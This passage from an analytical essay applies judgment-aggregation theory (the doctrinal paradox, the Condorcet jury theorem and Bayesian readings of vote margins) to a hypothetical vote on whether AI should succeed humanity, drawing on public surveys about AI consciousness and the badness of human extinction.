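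| 55% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 13% | 16% | Under 1% |

In the first row, all patterns are equally likely. With three voters, the two results then diverge only if one voter accepts both premises, another accepts only the first and another accepts only the second. This happens in six of the 64 possible combinations, or 9%. In a large group, each premise is as likely to pass as to fail, so both pass about a quarter of the time. The conclusion almost never wins a majority, because only about a quarter of the voters accept both premises. The probability of divergence therefore approaches 25%. With three premises, it approaches 12.5%, because all three pass an eighth of the time.

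These figures hold only if opinion is exactly balanced. In the second row, one percentage point has moved from "neither" to "accept both", so each premise has 51% support. As the group grows, both premises become almost certain to pass while the conclusion still fails, and the probability of divergence approaches 1. In the fourth row, the first premise has 51% support but the second has only 49%, so the second becomes almost certain to fail and the probability of divergence approaches 0. The probability also approaches opposite extremes in the fifth and sixth rows, because slightly less than half of the voters accept both premises in one and slightly more than half do in the other.

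List gives a matching condition for three premises. In a large group, divergence is almost certain if a given voter has a more than 50% chance of accepting each premise but a less than 50% chance of accepting all three. It is almost impossible if the chance of accepting at least one of the premises is below 50%, or if the chance of accepting all three is above 50%. In one of his examples, 49% of voters accept all three premises, 3% accept none, and 8% hold each of the six patterns in between. Each premise then has 73% support, and the probability of divergence approaches 1 as the group grows. If 51% accept all three and 1% accept none, each premise has 75% support and the probability approaches 0.

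With a million independent voters, chance typically moves a premise's support by only about 0.05 percentage points. In a national vote on succession, the probability that the two results diverge would therefore be close to 0 or 1 unless opinion were almost evenly split. An organiser may still be unsure whether they will diverge, mostly because nobody has measured voters' opinions.

List's model assumes that all voters have the same probability of holding each pattern of opinion, but real voters differ. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) drops this assumption. It analyzes an adversary who chooses each voter's probabilities from a permitted set, first to make divergence as likely as possible and then to make it as unlikely as possible. Voters' leanings can be related in any way, but the random variation around them must be independent from voter to voter. Every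 pattern of opinion must also have at least a small probability.

The result covers any number of premises, any connection rule and any quotas. As the number of voters grows, the highest and lowest probabilities of divergence that the adversary can achieve each behave in one of four ways: they are exactly zero, shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, or stay above some fixed level. The square-root case arises only when the conclusion depends on a single premise. So for the standard rule with an odd number of voters, three or more, divergence either becomes exponentially unlikely as the group grows or remains a real risk however large the group becomes.

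Liu and Xia give an example of each, using two premises. In the first, the adversary can give a voter either equal probabilities for all four patterns or a 4% chance of rejecting both premises and a 32% chance of each of the other three patterns. The risk persists whichever the adversary chooses for each voter. In the second, every voter has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both premises, and the risk disappears exponentially fast. The result also settles cases List left open, including the one in which all patterns are exactly equally likely. But it does not cover shocks that push everyone's opinion the same way, such as a frightening news story just before the vote.

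Data from real votes are scarce. Liu and Xia attribute this partly to the field's usual applications, such as courts, where decisions are infrequent and often private. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on the 1990 ballot in California. Two propositions passed and the third failed, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination, less than half the 12.5% average for the eight possible combinations. Californians did not vote on a conclusion that depended on the three results, so this isn't a case of divergence. If they had voted on adopting exactly that combination, it would presumably have lost heavily. List calls the evidence anecdotal, but it shows that separate majority votes on each question can select a combination that few voters chose.

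### When one answer goes with another

List notes that divergence is much less likely when voters who accept one premise strongly tend to accept the others, and impossible when everyone who accepts one accepts them all. In that case, support for succession equals support for each of the three premises, so the two procedures must agree.

The smaller the majorities for the premises, the more strongly voters' answers must be linked for the two results to agree. In the example with 60%, 65% and 55% support, suppose that the answers overlap as much as possible in one part of the electorate, so 55% of that part accept all three premises, and are unrelated in the rest, so only about 21% do. Succession wins the direct vote only if the first part makes up more than about 85% of the electorate. If each premise has 75% support instead, the shares accepting all three are 75% and about 42%, and the first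 part needs to be only about 24% of the electorate. Moderate links between answers therefore do little to prevent divergence when the premises pass narrowly.

Many people probably connect the first two premises. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports a March 2023 poll of 2,003 UK adults. When asked what an AI would have to do for them to consider it conscious, 62% said it would have to experience emotions and 52% said feel pain. For these people, a conscious AI can fare well or badly, but they don't necessarily expect it to fare well, so the link to flourishing may still be weak.

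The link with the third premise could instead be negative. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity survived and how bad extinction would be. The better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (correlation 0.51). People who were more optimistic in general also judged extinction to be worse (correlation 0.32). If optimists about humanity are also optimists about AI, they will tend to accept that the AI would flourish but reject the claim that extinction would not be bad. Fewer people would then accept all three premises than if the answers were unrelated, which makes divergence more likely. Schubert and colleagues did not ask about AI wellbeing, so this is a guess.

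### What surveys show about the premises

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful figures on consciousness. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to be nationally representative, and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. They told respondents that an AI has subjective experience if it perceives things or has feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from its own point of view. Some respondents estimated the probability that such AI systems would exist by particular dates.

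| Date | Median estimate, US adults | Median estimate, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

These are probabilities, not votes, but they suggest how a vote might go. A median of 60% means that at least half the respondents gave that estimate or a higher one. If people vote yes when they think something more likely than not, the first premise might pass in a ballot about AI in 2100, though it would have failed badly in one about the AI of 2024. However, the respondents were estimating whether any AI system would have subjective experience. Someone could be confident that one will by 2100 and still doubt that the AI that replaced humanity would be conscious.

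None of these surveys asked whether the AI would flourish. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports the closest questions, which were about what humanity should do "if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". In the 2023 survey, 67.9% agreed that we must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering, 56.9% that we must pay more attention to the welfare of such systems, and 50.4% that we must respect their personhood. The researchers defined "large language model" for respondents but not "suffering". The answers concern what we would owe to an AI that could suffer, and a person could accept or reject these duties whether they expected its life to go well or badly.

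The evidence on extinction is more direct. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two groups of Americans and one group of people in China what kind of outcome human extinction in the next 100 years would be.

| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
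| US, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |

In each sample, between 30% and 34% thought that extinction would not be bad (the last two columns combined). When Schubert and colleagues offered only "bad" and "not bad" as answers, 22% chose "not bad". The samples differ, but a middle option may attract some people who would otherwise choose "bad".

The third premise fails in all four samples. Under the standard rule, support for succession can't exceed support for the least popular premise, so at most about a third of these respondents could vote for it. Both procedures would therefore reject succession, whatever people thought about consciousness and flourishing. Sampling error is too small to change this. For the group of 251, it is about six percentage points either way, while the premise would need to gain 16 points to reach half.

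A different description of extinction might produce a larger change. Most participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues assumed that humanity would die out in a catastrophe with great suffering, whereas Shiller proposes a gradual and voluntary extinction. Still, participants on average considered extinction bad even without suffering. Schubert and colleagues also described disasters that left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a British sample of 252 people, 83% ranked no disaster as the best outcome and the sterilisation of everyone as the worst, as did 92% of 167 Americans. These results suggest that many people object to more than the killing, although being unable to have children is different from choosing not to, and neither study described happy artificial successors.

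If a gentler description did win a majority for the third premise, that majority might be narrow. There would then be a serious risk that the two results diverge, because when the premises pass narrowly, a majority seldom accepts all three. If a pilot survey shows 52% support for the third premise, the organiser should check how many of those supporters also accept the other two.

### What surveys show about succession

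*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll that provides the nearest evidence of opinion on the conclusion. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked just over 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies regard as successes. Of them, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. These questions are about AI ruling over living people, so they don't measure support for succession. Most people who reject rule by AI would probably also reject extinction followed by rule by AI, but the poll didn't test this.

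In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 47.9% of respondents agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. They were making a prediction, and may have been the people most opposed to succession.

No published survey seems to cover the same people's views on all three premises and on succession itself, so we can't estimate the size of any divergence from existing polls. Separate polls can rule divergence out if one premise fails, as those on extinction do under the standard rule. If every premise passes, we can't tell from separate polls whether a majority accepts all three, unless the shares add up to more than 250%. Comparing them with a separate poll on succession wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an apparent conflict might come from differences in the samples, dates or wording, or from voters who don't follow the rule.

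Under the mixed rule, we can conclude much less from the existing figures, because succession can pass without the premise about extinction. Suppose 31% accept the premise about extinction, 60% think the AI would be conscious and 55% think it would flourish if it were conscious. The 55% is invented, because the surveys provide no figure for it. The premise-based procedure permits succession, because the premises about consciousness and flourishing both pass. Support in a direct vote could be anywhere from 31% to 86%, and would be about 54% if the answers were unrelated. If only 45% accept the premise about flourishing, the premise-based procedure forbids succession, but support in a direct vote could still be anywhere from 31% to 76%.

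To find out whether the two results will diverge, an organiser would have to ask the same people all the questions, in the wording planned for the ballot, and count how many give each combination of answers. Under either rule, these counts determine the result if everyone follows the rule. A random sample of 1,000 would estimate support for succession to within about three percentage points. That would be enough to predict divergence if every premise had 60% support and only 21% of people accepted all three, but not if 49% did.

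## How often each procedure gets the right answer

A pilot survey can show that the two procedures will give different results, but not which result will be right. That depends on how well people judge the premises. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz used the Condorcet jury theorem to calculate how often each procedure reaches the correct conclusion, assuming there is one.

### A model with two premises

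Their example is a university department voting on whether a colleague should get tenure, which the colleague deserves only if both teaching and research are good enough. Succession has the same form if everyone already agrees that human extinction would not be bad. Two premises are then left: the AI would be conscious, and it would flourish if it were conscious. The model makes four assumptions:

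- The number of voters, *n*, is odd.
- All voters have the same competence, *p*, on every premise, whether the premise is true or false.
- Voters judge independently of one another, and each voter's judgment of one premise is independent of that voter's judgment of the other.
- Before anyone votes, each premise has the same probability *q* of being true, called its *prior*, and the truth of one premise makes no difference to the chance that the other is true.

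A university could estimate *q* from its past candidates, but there are no past AI successors, so for succession *q* can only be a best guess. Surveys can measure the share of voters who accept the premise, but that share is not *q*.

Let Maj(*x*) be the probability that more than half of the voters do something that each of them does with probability *x*. It is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *x*ᵏ(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. The majority's chance of judging a given premise correctly is *M* = Maj(*p*).

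Under the premise-based procedure, the group judges each premise correctly with probability *M*. If both premises are true, the group must judge both correctly to approve succession, which happens with probability *M*². If only one is true, succession should not happen, and the group approves it only by judging the true premise correctly and the false one incorrectly. If neither is true, the group approves succession only by getting both wrong.

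Under the conclusion-based procedure, each voter first combines two judgments that are each right with probability *p*, and the group then takes the majority of the resulting conclusions.

| | Probability | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | *q*² | *M*² | Maj(*p*²) |
| Only one true | 2*q*(1 − *q*) | 1 − *M*(1 − *M*) | Maj(1 − *p*(1 − *p*)) |
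| Neither true | (1 − *q*)² | 1 − (1 − *M*)² | Maj(1 − (1 − *p*)²) |

A procedure's overall probability of being right is the sum of its three entries, each multiplied by the probability in the same row. Suppose three voters each have 60% competence, so *M* is 0.648, and each premise has a 50% prior ("even priors" from here on).

| | Probability | Premise-based procedure is right | Conclusion-based procedure is right |
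|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 25% | 42% | 30% |
| Only one true | 50% | 77% | 85% |
| Neither true | 25% | 88% | 93% |
| Overall | | 71% | 73% |

When each premise is as likely to be true as false, the conclusion-based procedure gets the right answer slightly more often than the premise-based one. It does much worse when succession should happen, but that is only a quarter of the time.

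Some of these correct answers are lucky. Suppose the AI would be conscious but would not flourish, and the group decides that it would flourish but not be conscious. The group correctly rejects succession but gets both premises wrong. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore use a second measure, being *right for the right reasons*, which means reaching the correct conclusion and judging every premise correctly. The premise-based procedure does this with probability *M*², whichever premises are true. The conclusion-based procedure gives the group no view on the premises, so Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as right for the right reasons when more than half of the voters each judge both premises correctly, which has probability Maj(*p*²). With three voters at 60% competence, these probabilities are 42% and 30% respectively.

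The premise-based procedure always does at least as well as the conclusion-based one on this measure. If more than half of the voters judge both premises correctly, then more than half judge each premise correctly. The reverse doesn't follow, because the two majorities may contain different people. This argument doesn't depend on any probabilities, so it also holds for three premises and for voters who make the same mistakes. In the model, as the number of voters grows, the premise-based procedure becomes almost certain to be right for the right reasons if competence is above 50%. The conclusion-based procedure needs competence above 70.7%, the square root of one half, and otherwise becomes almost certain not to be right for the right reasons. A later section discusses whether a group should care about its reasons.

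### Why the truth of the conclusion matters

When the rule requires every premise to be true, the two procedures disagree only when the premise-based one results in a yes and the conclusion-based one in a no. The premise-based procedure is therefore right more often if succession should happen, and the conclusion-based procedure if it should not. Grofman reached the same result for juries in *The Accuracy of Group Majorities for Disjunctive and Conjunctive Decision Tasks* (1985), a year before Kornhauser and Sager published *Unpacking the Court*.

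Grofman's main case has three jurors and a charge that requires proof of two elements. If both are true, each juror judges the whole charge correctly with probability *p*², so a majority does so with probability 3*p*⁴ − 2*p*⁶. If the jurors vote on each element separately, the majority gets both right with probability (3*p*² − 2*p*³)². The second probability is larger by 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)², which is positive for any competence between 0 and 1. The advice is reversed when either element is enough to prove the charge. Separate votes are then better if the charge is false, and a single vote is better if it is true.

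Miyashita shows in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* that, under majority voting, a yes from the conclusion-based procedure guarantees a yes from the premise-based procedure only if the rule requires every premise. The mixed rule therefore has no such guarantee.

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is right more often in most cases, even when right conclusions reached through mistaken premises count. Small groups, low competence and unlikely premises favour the conclusion-based procedure. Small or less competent groups make more mistakes about the premises, but these can still lead to the right conclusion if it is "no". "No" is the right conclusion more often when the premises are unlikely to be true.

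Group size makes a large difference. With two premises and even priors, three voters need a competence of about 71% for the premise-based procedure to be the better one, while 101 voters need only about 53%. The prior can also reverse the ranking. If three voters have 70% competence and each premise has a 20% prior, the conclusion-based procedure is right 93% of the time and the premise-based procedure 90%. With 80% priors, the figures are 63% and 70%.

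In the case with 20% priors, both premises are true only 4% of the time, so a group that always rejected succession without voting would be right 96% of the time, more often than with either procedure. A high accuracy score may therefore mean only that the question usually has the same answer, so it helps to compare each procedure's score with the score for always rejecting.

Grofman concludes from his result that a group should vote on the premises if the conclusion is more likely to be true than false, or if wrongly rejecting it would be worse than wrongly accepting it. Otherwise, the group should vote on the conclusion. (The next section covers cases where one mistake is worse than the other.) The advice about likelihood is too simple because it ignores how much the procedures differ in accuracy. Suppose 101 voters, each right about any given premise 60% of the time, consider two independent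 premises that are each 50% likely to be true. Succession should happen only 25% of the time, so Grofman would advise a direct vote on it. But that vote would be right about 75% of the time, no better than never approving succession, while voting on the premises would be right about 98% of the time. Voting on the premises is slightly less accurate than the direct vote when succession should not happen, but much more accurate when it should.

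### Three premises

The standard rule has three premises, including the one about extinction. If all three are true, a voter reaches the correct conclusion only by judging all of them correctly, which happens with probability *p*³. A voter who is right about each premise 70% of the time is right about all three only 34% of the time, so most such voters would vote against succession even though it should happen.

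List proved that if all the premises are true, a conclusion-based vote becomes almost certain to give the wrong answer as the number of voters grows, unless competence (*p*) is above a threshold. For three premises the threshold is the cube root of one half, about 79.4%, because *p*³ is more than one half only above that value. The premise-based procedure becomes almost certain to give the right answer as the number of voters grows if competence is above 50%.

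If at least one premise is false, a voter approves succession only by misjudging at least one premise. With competence above 50%, the probability that a voter approves never exceeds about 15%, so a large conclusion-based vote almost certainly rejects succession, which is the right answer in this case. As the number of voters grows, the conclusion-based procedure approaches certainty of being right faster than the premise-based procedure does.

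So when competence is between 50% and 79.4%, a large group voting on the conclusion will almost certainly reject succession, whether or not it should happen. Learning the result therefore gives no one a reason to change their mind about succession.

Adding voters makes this worse. If all three premises are true and competence is 70%, a conclusion-based vote approves succession 27% of the time with three voters, 14% with 11 and less than 0.1% with 101. Each voter is probably right about any given premise but probably wrong about the conclusion. By the jury theorem, adding voters therefore makes the majority more likely to be right about each premise and more likely to be wrong about the conclusion.

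List's threshold rises with the number of premises, from 70.7% for two to 79.4% for three and 87.1% for five. If an organiser splits "flourish" into three questions, making five premises in total, voters need to judge each premise correctly more than 87.1% of the time before the majority in a large direct vote can correctly conclude that succession should happen. Specialists disagree on these questions, so this is a high standard.

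The threshold also assumes that each voter's answers are independent. List notes that if every voter is either right about all the premises or wrong about all of them, a voter's competence on the conclusion is the same as on each premise, so the direct vote works whenever that competence is above 50%. Partial links have a smaller effect. Suppose all three premises are true and each voter has 70% competence on each premise. If voters get all the premises right or all of them wrong in some cases, and judge them independently in the rest, the direct vote succeeds in a large group only if the first kind makes up more than about 44% of cases. At 55% competence, the figure rises to about 87%. Someone who understands machine minds well may judge both consciousness and flourishing better than most people do, but it is harder to see why this would help them judge how bad extinction is.

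The same calculation gives the opposite result for the mixed rule. If competence is between 50% and about 60%, a large direct vote almost certainly permits succession in all eight possible situations, including the one where the AI is neither conscious nor flourishing and extinction would be bad. Voters who are only slightly better than chance accept each premise about half the time, and five of the eight combinations of answers satisfy the mixed rule, so the result depends more on the form of the rule than on the facts. This problem disappears at a lower level of competence under the mixed rule, where a large direct vote is almost certain to be right in every situation once competence exceeds about 65%.

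### A vote by 101 people

List's results describe what happens as groups grow without limit, but we can also calculate how often each procedure is right for a group of a given size. Suppose 101 people vote under the standard rule, with even priors and the same independence assumptions as before. All three premises are true 12.5% of the time, so a group that never approved succession would be right 87.5% of the time.

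At even priors, the premise-based procedure approves succession an eighth of the time, whatever the voters' competence. A proportion *M*³ of these approvals are correct. The rest are *false yeses*, which approve succession when it should not happen. *False noes*, which reject succession when it should happen, are equally common. Each type of error has probability (1 − *M*³)/8, so the procedure is right with probability 3/4 + *M*³/4.

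| Competence | Premise-based: right | Conclusion-based: right | Premise-based: right for the right reasons | Conclusion-based: right for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 82% | 87.5% | 28% | Almost 0% |
| 55% | 90% | 87.5% | 60% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 98% | 87.5% | 94% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 87.5% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 75% | Over 99.9% | 88% | Over 99.9% | 6% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 60% |
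| 85% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The conclusion-based procedure scores the same whether voter competence is 52% or 55% because it almost never approves succession at either level. At 52%, it is right more often than the premise-based procedure, but only because rejecting succession is usually right. The premise-based procedure does worse than never approving succession because the majority on each premise is right only about 66% of the time. All three majorities are therefore right only 28% of the time, and nearly three out of four approvals are mistaken.

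The premise-based procedure does better than the other when *M*³ is more than one half, so the majority on each premise must be right at least 79.4% of the time. This is List's threshold applied to the majority instead of the individual voter. With 101 voters, an individual competence of about 54% is enough. The figure falls to about 51.3% with 1,001 voters and 50.04% with a million.

A national vote on the premises may need voters who are more than barely better than chance, because the figure for a million voters assumes that they judge independently. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds under some influence from opinion leaders, and that a majority remains more trustworthy than a single voter if the influence isn't overwhelming. But shared sources may make a national electorate perform more like a group of 101 or fewer, and whether voters are right 52% or 55% of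 the time would then matter again.

The accuracy of the premise-based procedure also depends on the priors. It beats never approving only if each premise that passes is then more than 79.4% likely to be true. At even priors, this likelihood depends only on the majority's reliability, but a majority must be more reliable to raise an unlikely premise above that threshold. The 101 voters need a competence of about 58% if the priors are 20%, while anything above 50% is enough if the priors are 80%. People who agree about the voters' competence may therefore disagree about which procedure is more accurate because they disagree about how plausible the premises are.

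If voters' competence is below 50%, the premise-based procedure fails in a more dangerous way. At 45%, the majority on each premise is right only about 16% of the time, and the procedure is right about 75% of the time overall. With a larger electorate, it would reject succession when all three premises were true and approve it when all three were false. In the latter case, an AI that was neither conscious nor able to flourish would replace humanity, whose extinction would be bad. The conclusion-based procedure would still be right 87.5% of the time because it would always reject succession. Voters may well be better than chance on one premise and worse on another, which a later section covers.

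### Other ways to count the same ballots

A group that has every voter's answers to all the premises can also use the *situation-based procedure*, which Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) propose in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*. The group adopts the most popular complete set of answers. With three premises there are eight possible sets, and a set can win without a majority. In a tie, the group adopts the set held by the member with the lowest number on the list. The group then has a decision and a set of reasons that at least some of its members hold.

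Hartmann and Sprenger introduced this procedure because they thought the earlier comparison of procedures on right reasons was unfair. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), the longer version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, counts a vote as a failure unless more than half of the voters hold the correct set of answers. With eight possible sets, the correct one can easily be the most popular and still fall far short of half the votes. If competence is 60%, for example, about 22% of voters are expected to hold the correct set, against about 14% for each of the next most popular sets.

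The premise-based procedure also does best in the fairer comparison, against other unbiased procedures. Hartmann and Sprenger prove that if competence is above 50%, it is the most likely of these to get every premise right, for any number of voters and any priors. A procedure is unbiased if it treats yes and no alike, so that if all voters reversed their answers to one premise, the group would reverse its answer to that premise and keep its other answers. Such a procedure has the same chance of getting every premise right whichever premises are true, so the priors make no difference and we can assume that all situations are equally likely at the start. The best choice is then the situation that the votes support most strongly. Because the judgments are independent, that is the situation in which the majority is right about every premise.

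According to Hartmann and Sprenger, the situation-based procedure is often only slightly less reliable than the premise-based one. The gap is larger with three premises and 101 voters. By a rough calculation using a normal approximation, the situation-based procedure has about a 45% chance of getting everything right at 55% competence, compared with 60% for the premise-based procedure. At 60% competence, the figures are about 77% and 94%. The situation-based procedure wastes information by dividing the voters among eight sets of answers, since a voter who is right about two premises and wrong about the third gives the correct set no support.

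In exchange, the group gets a set of answers that somebody supports. In the opening example, the premise-based procedure commits the group to three yeses, although no voter answered yes to all three questions. Hartmann and Sprenger accept that this may make the premise-based procedure unsuitable where the whole set of answers needs considerable support, and that a public body may refuse to let a calculation replace its final vote.

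*Distance-based procedures* use the votes on the premises and the conclusion together. Pigozzi and Hartmann's *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking* describes a method that computer scientists developed for combining databases that contradict one another. For each consistent set of answers to the premises and conclusion, the group counts how many individual answers would have to change for every voter to agree with that set. It adopts the set that needs the fewest changes.

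The example has seven voters and two premises. Applied to succession, it has three voters who accept both premises and therefore succession, two who accept only the premise about consciousness, and two who accept only the premise about flourishing.

| The AI would be conscious | It would flourish if it were conscious | AI should succeed humanity | Answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
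| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | No | No | 10 |
| No | Yes | No | 10 |
| No | No | No | 13 |

The merging method approves succession. The premise-based procedure also approves it, since both premises pass by five votes to two. The situation-based procedure does too, since three voters hold the first set of answers and no other set has more than two supporters. Only the direct vote rejects succession, by four to three.

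The merging method approves succession when the share of voters who accept the least popular premise and the share who accept succession add up to more than 100%. In this example the shares are about 71% and 43%, so it approves succession. In the opening example they are 67% and 0%, so it rejects succession, although it leaves a three-way tie over which premise was wrong.

*Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) treats the merging method as one of a continuous family, which varies in how much weight the votes on the conclusion get compared with the votes on each premise. Zero weight gives the premise-based procedure, equal weight gives the merging method, and as the weight grows without limit the method becomes the conclusion-based procedure. The more weight the conclusion gets, the more competent voters have to be for a large group to approve a true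 conclusion. The paper gives the competence thresholds for two premises, and its condition for approval also yields the thresholds for three.

| | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | 50% | 50% |
| Merging method | 61.8% | 68.2% |
| Conclusion-based procedure | 70.7% | 79.4% |

The merging method is a compromise, but it has the same main weakness as the direct vote, over a smaller range. With 101 voters at 55% or 60% competence, it would almost never approve succession, so it would also score about 87.5%.

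Pigozzi and Hartmann report simulations that are more favourable to merging. With three voters, two premises and even priors, merging beat both the premise-based and the conclusion-based procedures, both when only the conclusion had to be right and when the premises did too. In larger groups, merging did best when voters were moderately competent, and the premise-based procedure was slightly better when they were highly competent. But their calculation counts merging as successful when the correct set of answers ties for first place. With three voters ties are common, because the pattern of votes that makes the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures disagree also produces a three-way tie under merging. The reasoning in Hartmann and Sprenger's proof also shows that, with even priors and competence above 50%, no method of choosing a single set of answers can be right about all the premises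 more often than the premise-based procedure. So merging's advantage on that measure must come from the ties.

They also found that in larger groups, when each premise had a 20% prior probability of being true, merging was almost always right if competence was close to 50%. Votes are then little better than coin tosses and provide little evidence about the premises. Merging almost always rejects the conclusion in these cases, and with two premises, rejection is right 96% of the time.

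Hartmann and colleagues also compare these methods with the best possible use of the ballots. Someone who knew the priors and the voters' competence could use Bayes' theorem to calculate the conclusion's probability given all the votes, and approve it if that probability was above one half. With 11 voters, two premises and 70% priors, the premise-based procedure came very close to this ideal.

When majorities are narrow, the premise-based procedure can accept a conclusion that is probably false, because it ignores the size of the majorities. Suppose 101 voters, each with a 55% chance of judging any premise correctly, pass all three premises by 51 votes to 50, and each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote. Each premise is then only 55% likely to be true, and the probability that all three are true is about 17%, so rejecting succession is more likely to be right. If each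 premise passes by 54 to 47, the probability that all three are true rises to about 52%. An organiser who could estimate the voters' competence would therefore do better to consider the margins as well as which premises passed.

In practice nobody knows how competent the voters are. Hartmann and colleagues tested what happens when the person applying Bayes' theorem misjudges this, using 11 voters with true competences of 55% and 67%. Overestimating competence did little harm, since the calculation still did at least as well as the premise-based procedure. Underestimating it could make the decisions very unreliable. They conclude that it is safer to trust an advisory board too much than too little. This conclusion depends on the board's members being better than chance.

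## Deciding which result to follow when the votes diverge

The accuracy figures so far are averages over all possible votes, including the many in which the two procedures agree, so they can be misleading when the procedures disagree. With 101 voters at 52% competence, for example, the premise-based procedure was right 82% of the time overall, but almost three in four of its approvals were mistaken. After a divergence, the organiser also knows how many people accepted each premise. Depending on those counts, either result may be more likely to be correct.

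### The probability given the counts

Bayes' theorem turns the counts into a probability. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the chance that a premise is true divided by the chance that it is false. A voter with competence *p* accepts a true premise with probability *p* and a false one with probability 1 − *p*. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each no vote divides them by the same number. Yes and no votes cancel in pairs, so only the *margin* matters, which is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes:

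odds that the premise is true = prior odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^margin

The organiser converts the odds for each premise back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds, then multiplies the three probabilities to get the probability that succession should happen. This again assumes that the voters are independent of one another, and that the premises are too.

In the opening example, each premise passes by two votes to one, a margin of 1. Two of the three votes cancel out, so the group knows no more about each premise than a single voter would. With 60% competence and even priors, the odds that each premise is true are 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The probability that all three are true is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the direct vote's "no" has about a 78% chance of being right.

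The fact that all three voters reject succession adds nothing to this calculation. Suppose two of them had accepted every premise and the third had accepted none. Each premise would still pass by two to one, succession would win the direct vote, and the probability that it should happen would still be 22%. What makes the premise-based yes doubtful is the narrow margins, not the disagreement with the other vote. (This would change if some voters were better judges of everything than others, because it would then matter who accepted what.)

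The table gives the probability that succession should happen when 101 people vote, all three premises pass by the same margin and the priors are even.

| Votes on each premise | Margin | 52% competence | 55% competence | 60% competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–50 | 1 | 14% | 17% | 22% |
| 52–49 | 3 | 18% | 27% | 46% |
| 55–46 | 9 | 30% | 63% | 93% |
| 61–40 | 21 | 60% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

At 55% competence, the organiser should expect the no to be right if the margins are 3, and the yes if they are 9. An organiser who knew only that the votes had diverged would put the probability at about 60%, the average over all the counts that could have produced the divergence.

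Succession can't be more likely to be right than its weakest premise is to be true. If the extinction premise passes by 52 to 49 and each voter is 55% likely to be right, the premise is 65% likely to be true, so succession is at most 65% likely to be right, however many people accept the other two premises. The surveys described earlier suggest that extinction would be the weakest premise, so its margin probably deserves the most attention.

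Priors matter as much as they did for average accuracy. With margins of 9 votes and 55% competence, the probability is 63% if each premise has a 50% prior, 22% if each has a 20% prior, and 89% if each has an 80% prior. Lowering each prior from 50% to 20% has the same effect as reducing each margin by about seven votes.

### Why a narrow margin in a large electorate proves little

Taken literally, the model implies that everyone should follow the premises when the votes of a large electorate diverge. If all three premises are true and competence is between 50% and 79.4%, List's results imply that a large group is almost certain to produce a divergence. If a premise is false, a large group of better-than-chance voters almost certainly rejects it, so divergence almost never happens. Alabert and Farré (2021) note this for two premises in *The doctrinal paradox*. A divergence in a national vote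 would therefore be close to proof that succession should happen.

The formula can assign near-certainty on the basis of a vote that most people would call a tie, because it depends only on the margin and not on the number of voters. At 55% competence and even priors, margins of 39 votes on all three premises make succession 99.9% likely to be right, whether each vote is 70 to 31 among 101 voters or 500,020 to 499,981 among 1,000,001.

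They would be right, because such a result is evidence against the model. If a million independent voters had 55% competence, about 55% of them would accept a true premise and about 45% a false one, and chance would typically move the share by only 0.05 percentage points. A share of 50.002% is about 5 points from both predictions, a hundred times the typical variation. The formula still gives near-certainty because it only compares the two explanations, and one is much less improbable than the other, even though the count rules out both.

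One better explanation is that competence is much closer to 50%. Suppose 52% of a million voters accept a premise. In the model, either the premise is true and voters are right 52% of the time, or it is false and they are right 48% of the time. Both possibilities fit the count equally well, so the organiser needs some other reason to think that voters judge this premise better than chance, and adding more voters won't provide one.

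The other explanation is that voters share their mistakes. Suppose a million voters each copy one of 101 independent, equally popular sources, and each source has 55% competence. If 53 sources endorse each premise, the premises pass with 52.5% of the vote. But there are only 101 independent judgments, with a margin of 5, so the probability that succession is right is about 39%, and the organiser should expect the no vote to be right. Treating all the voters as independent would give a margin of about 50,000 and wrongly make it seem certain that succession was right.

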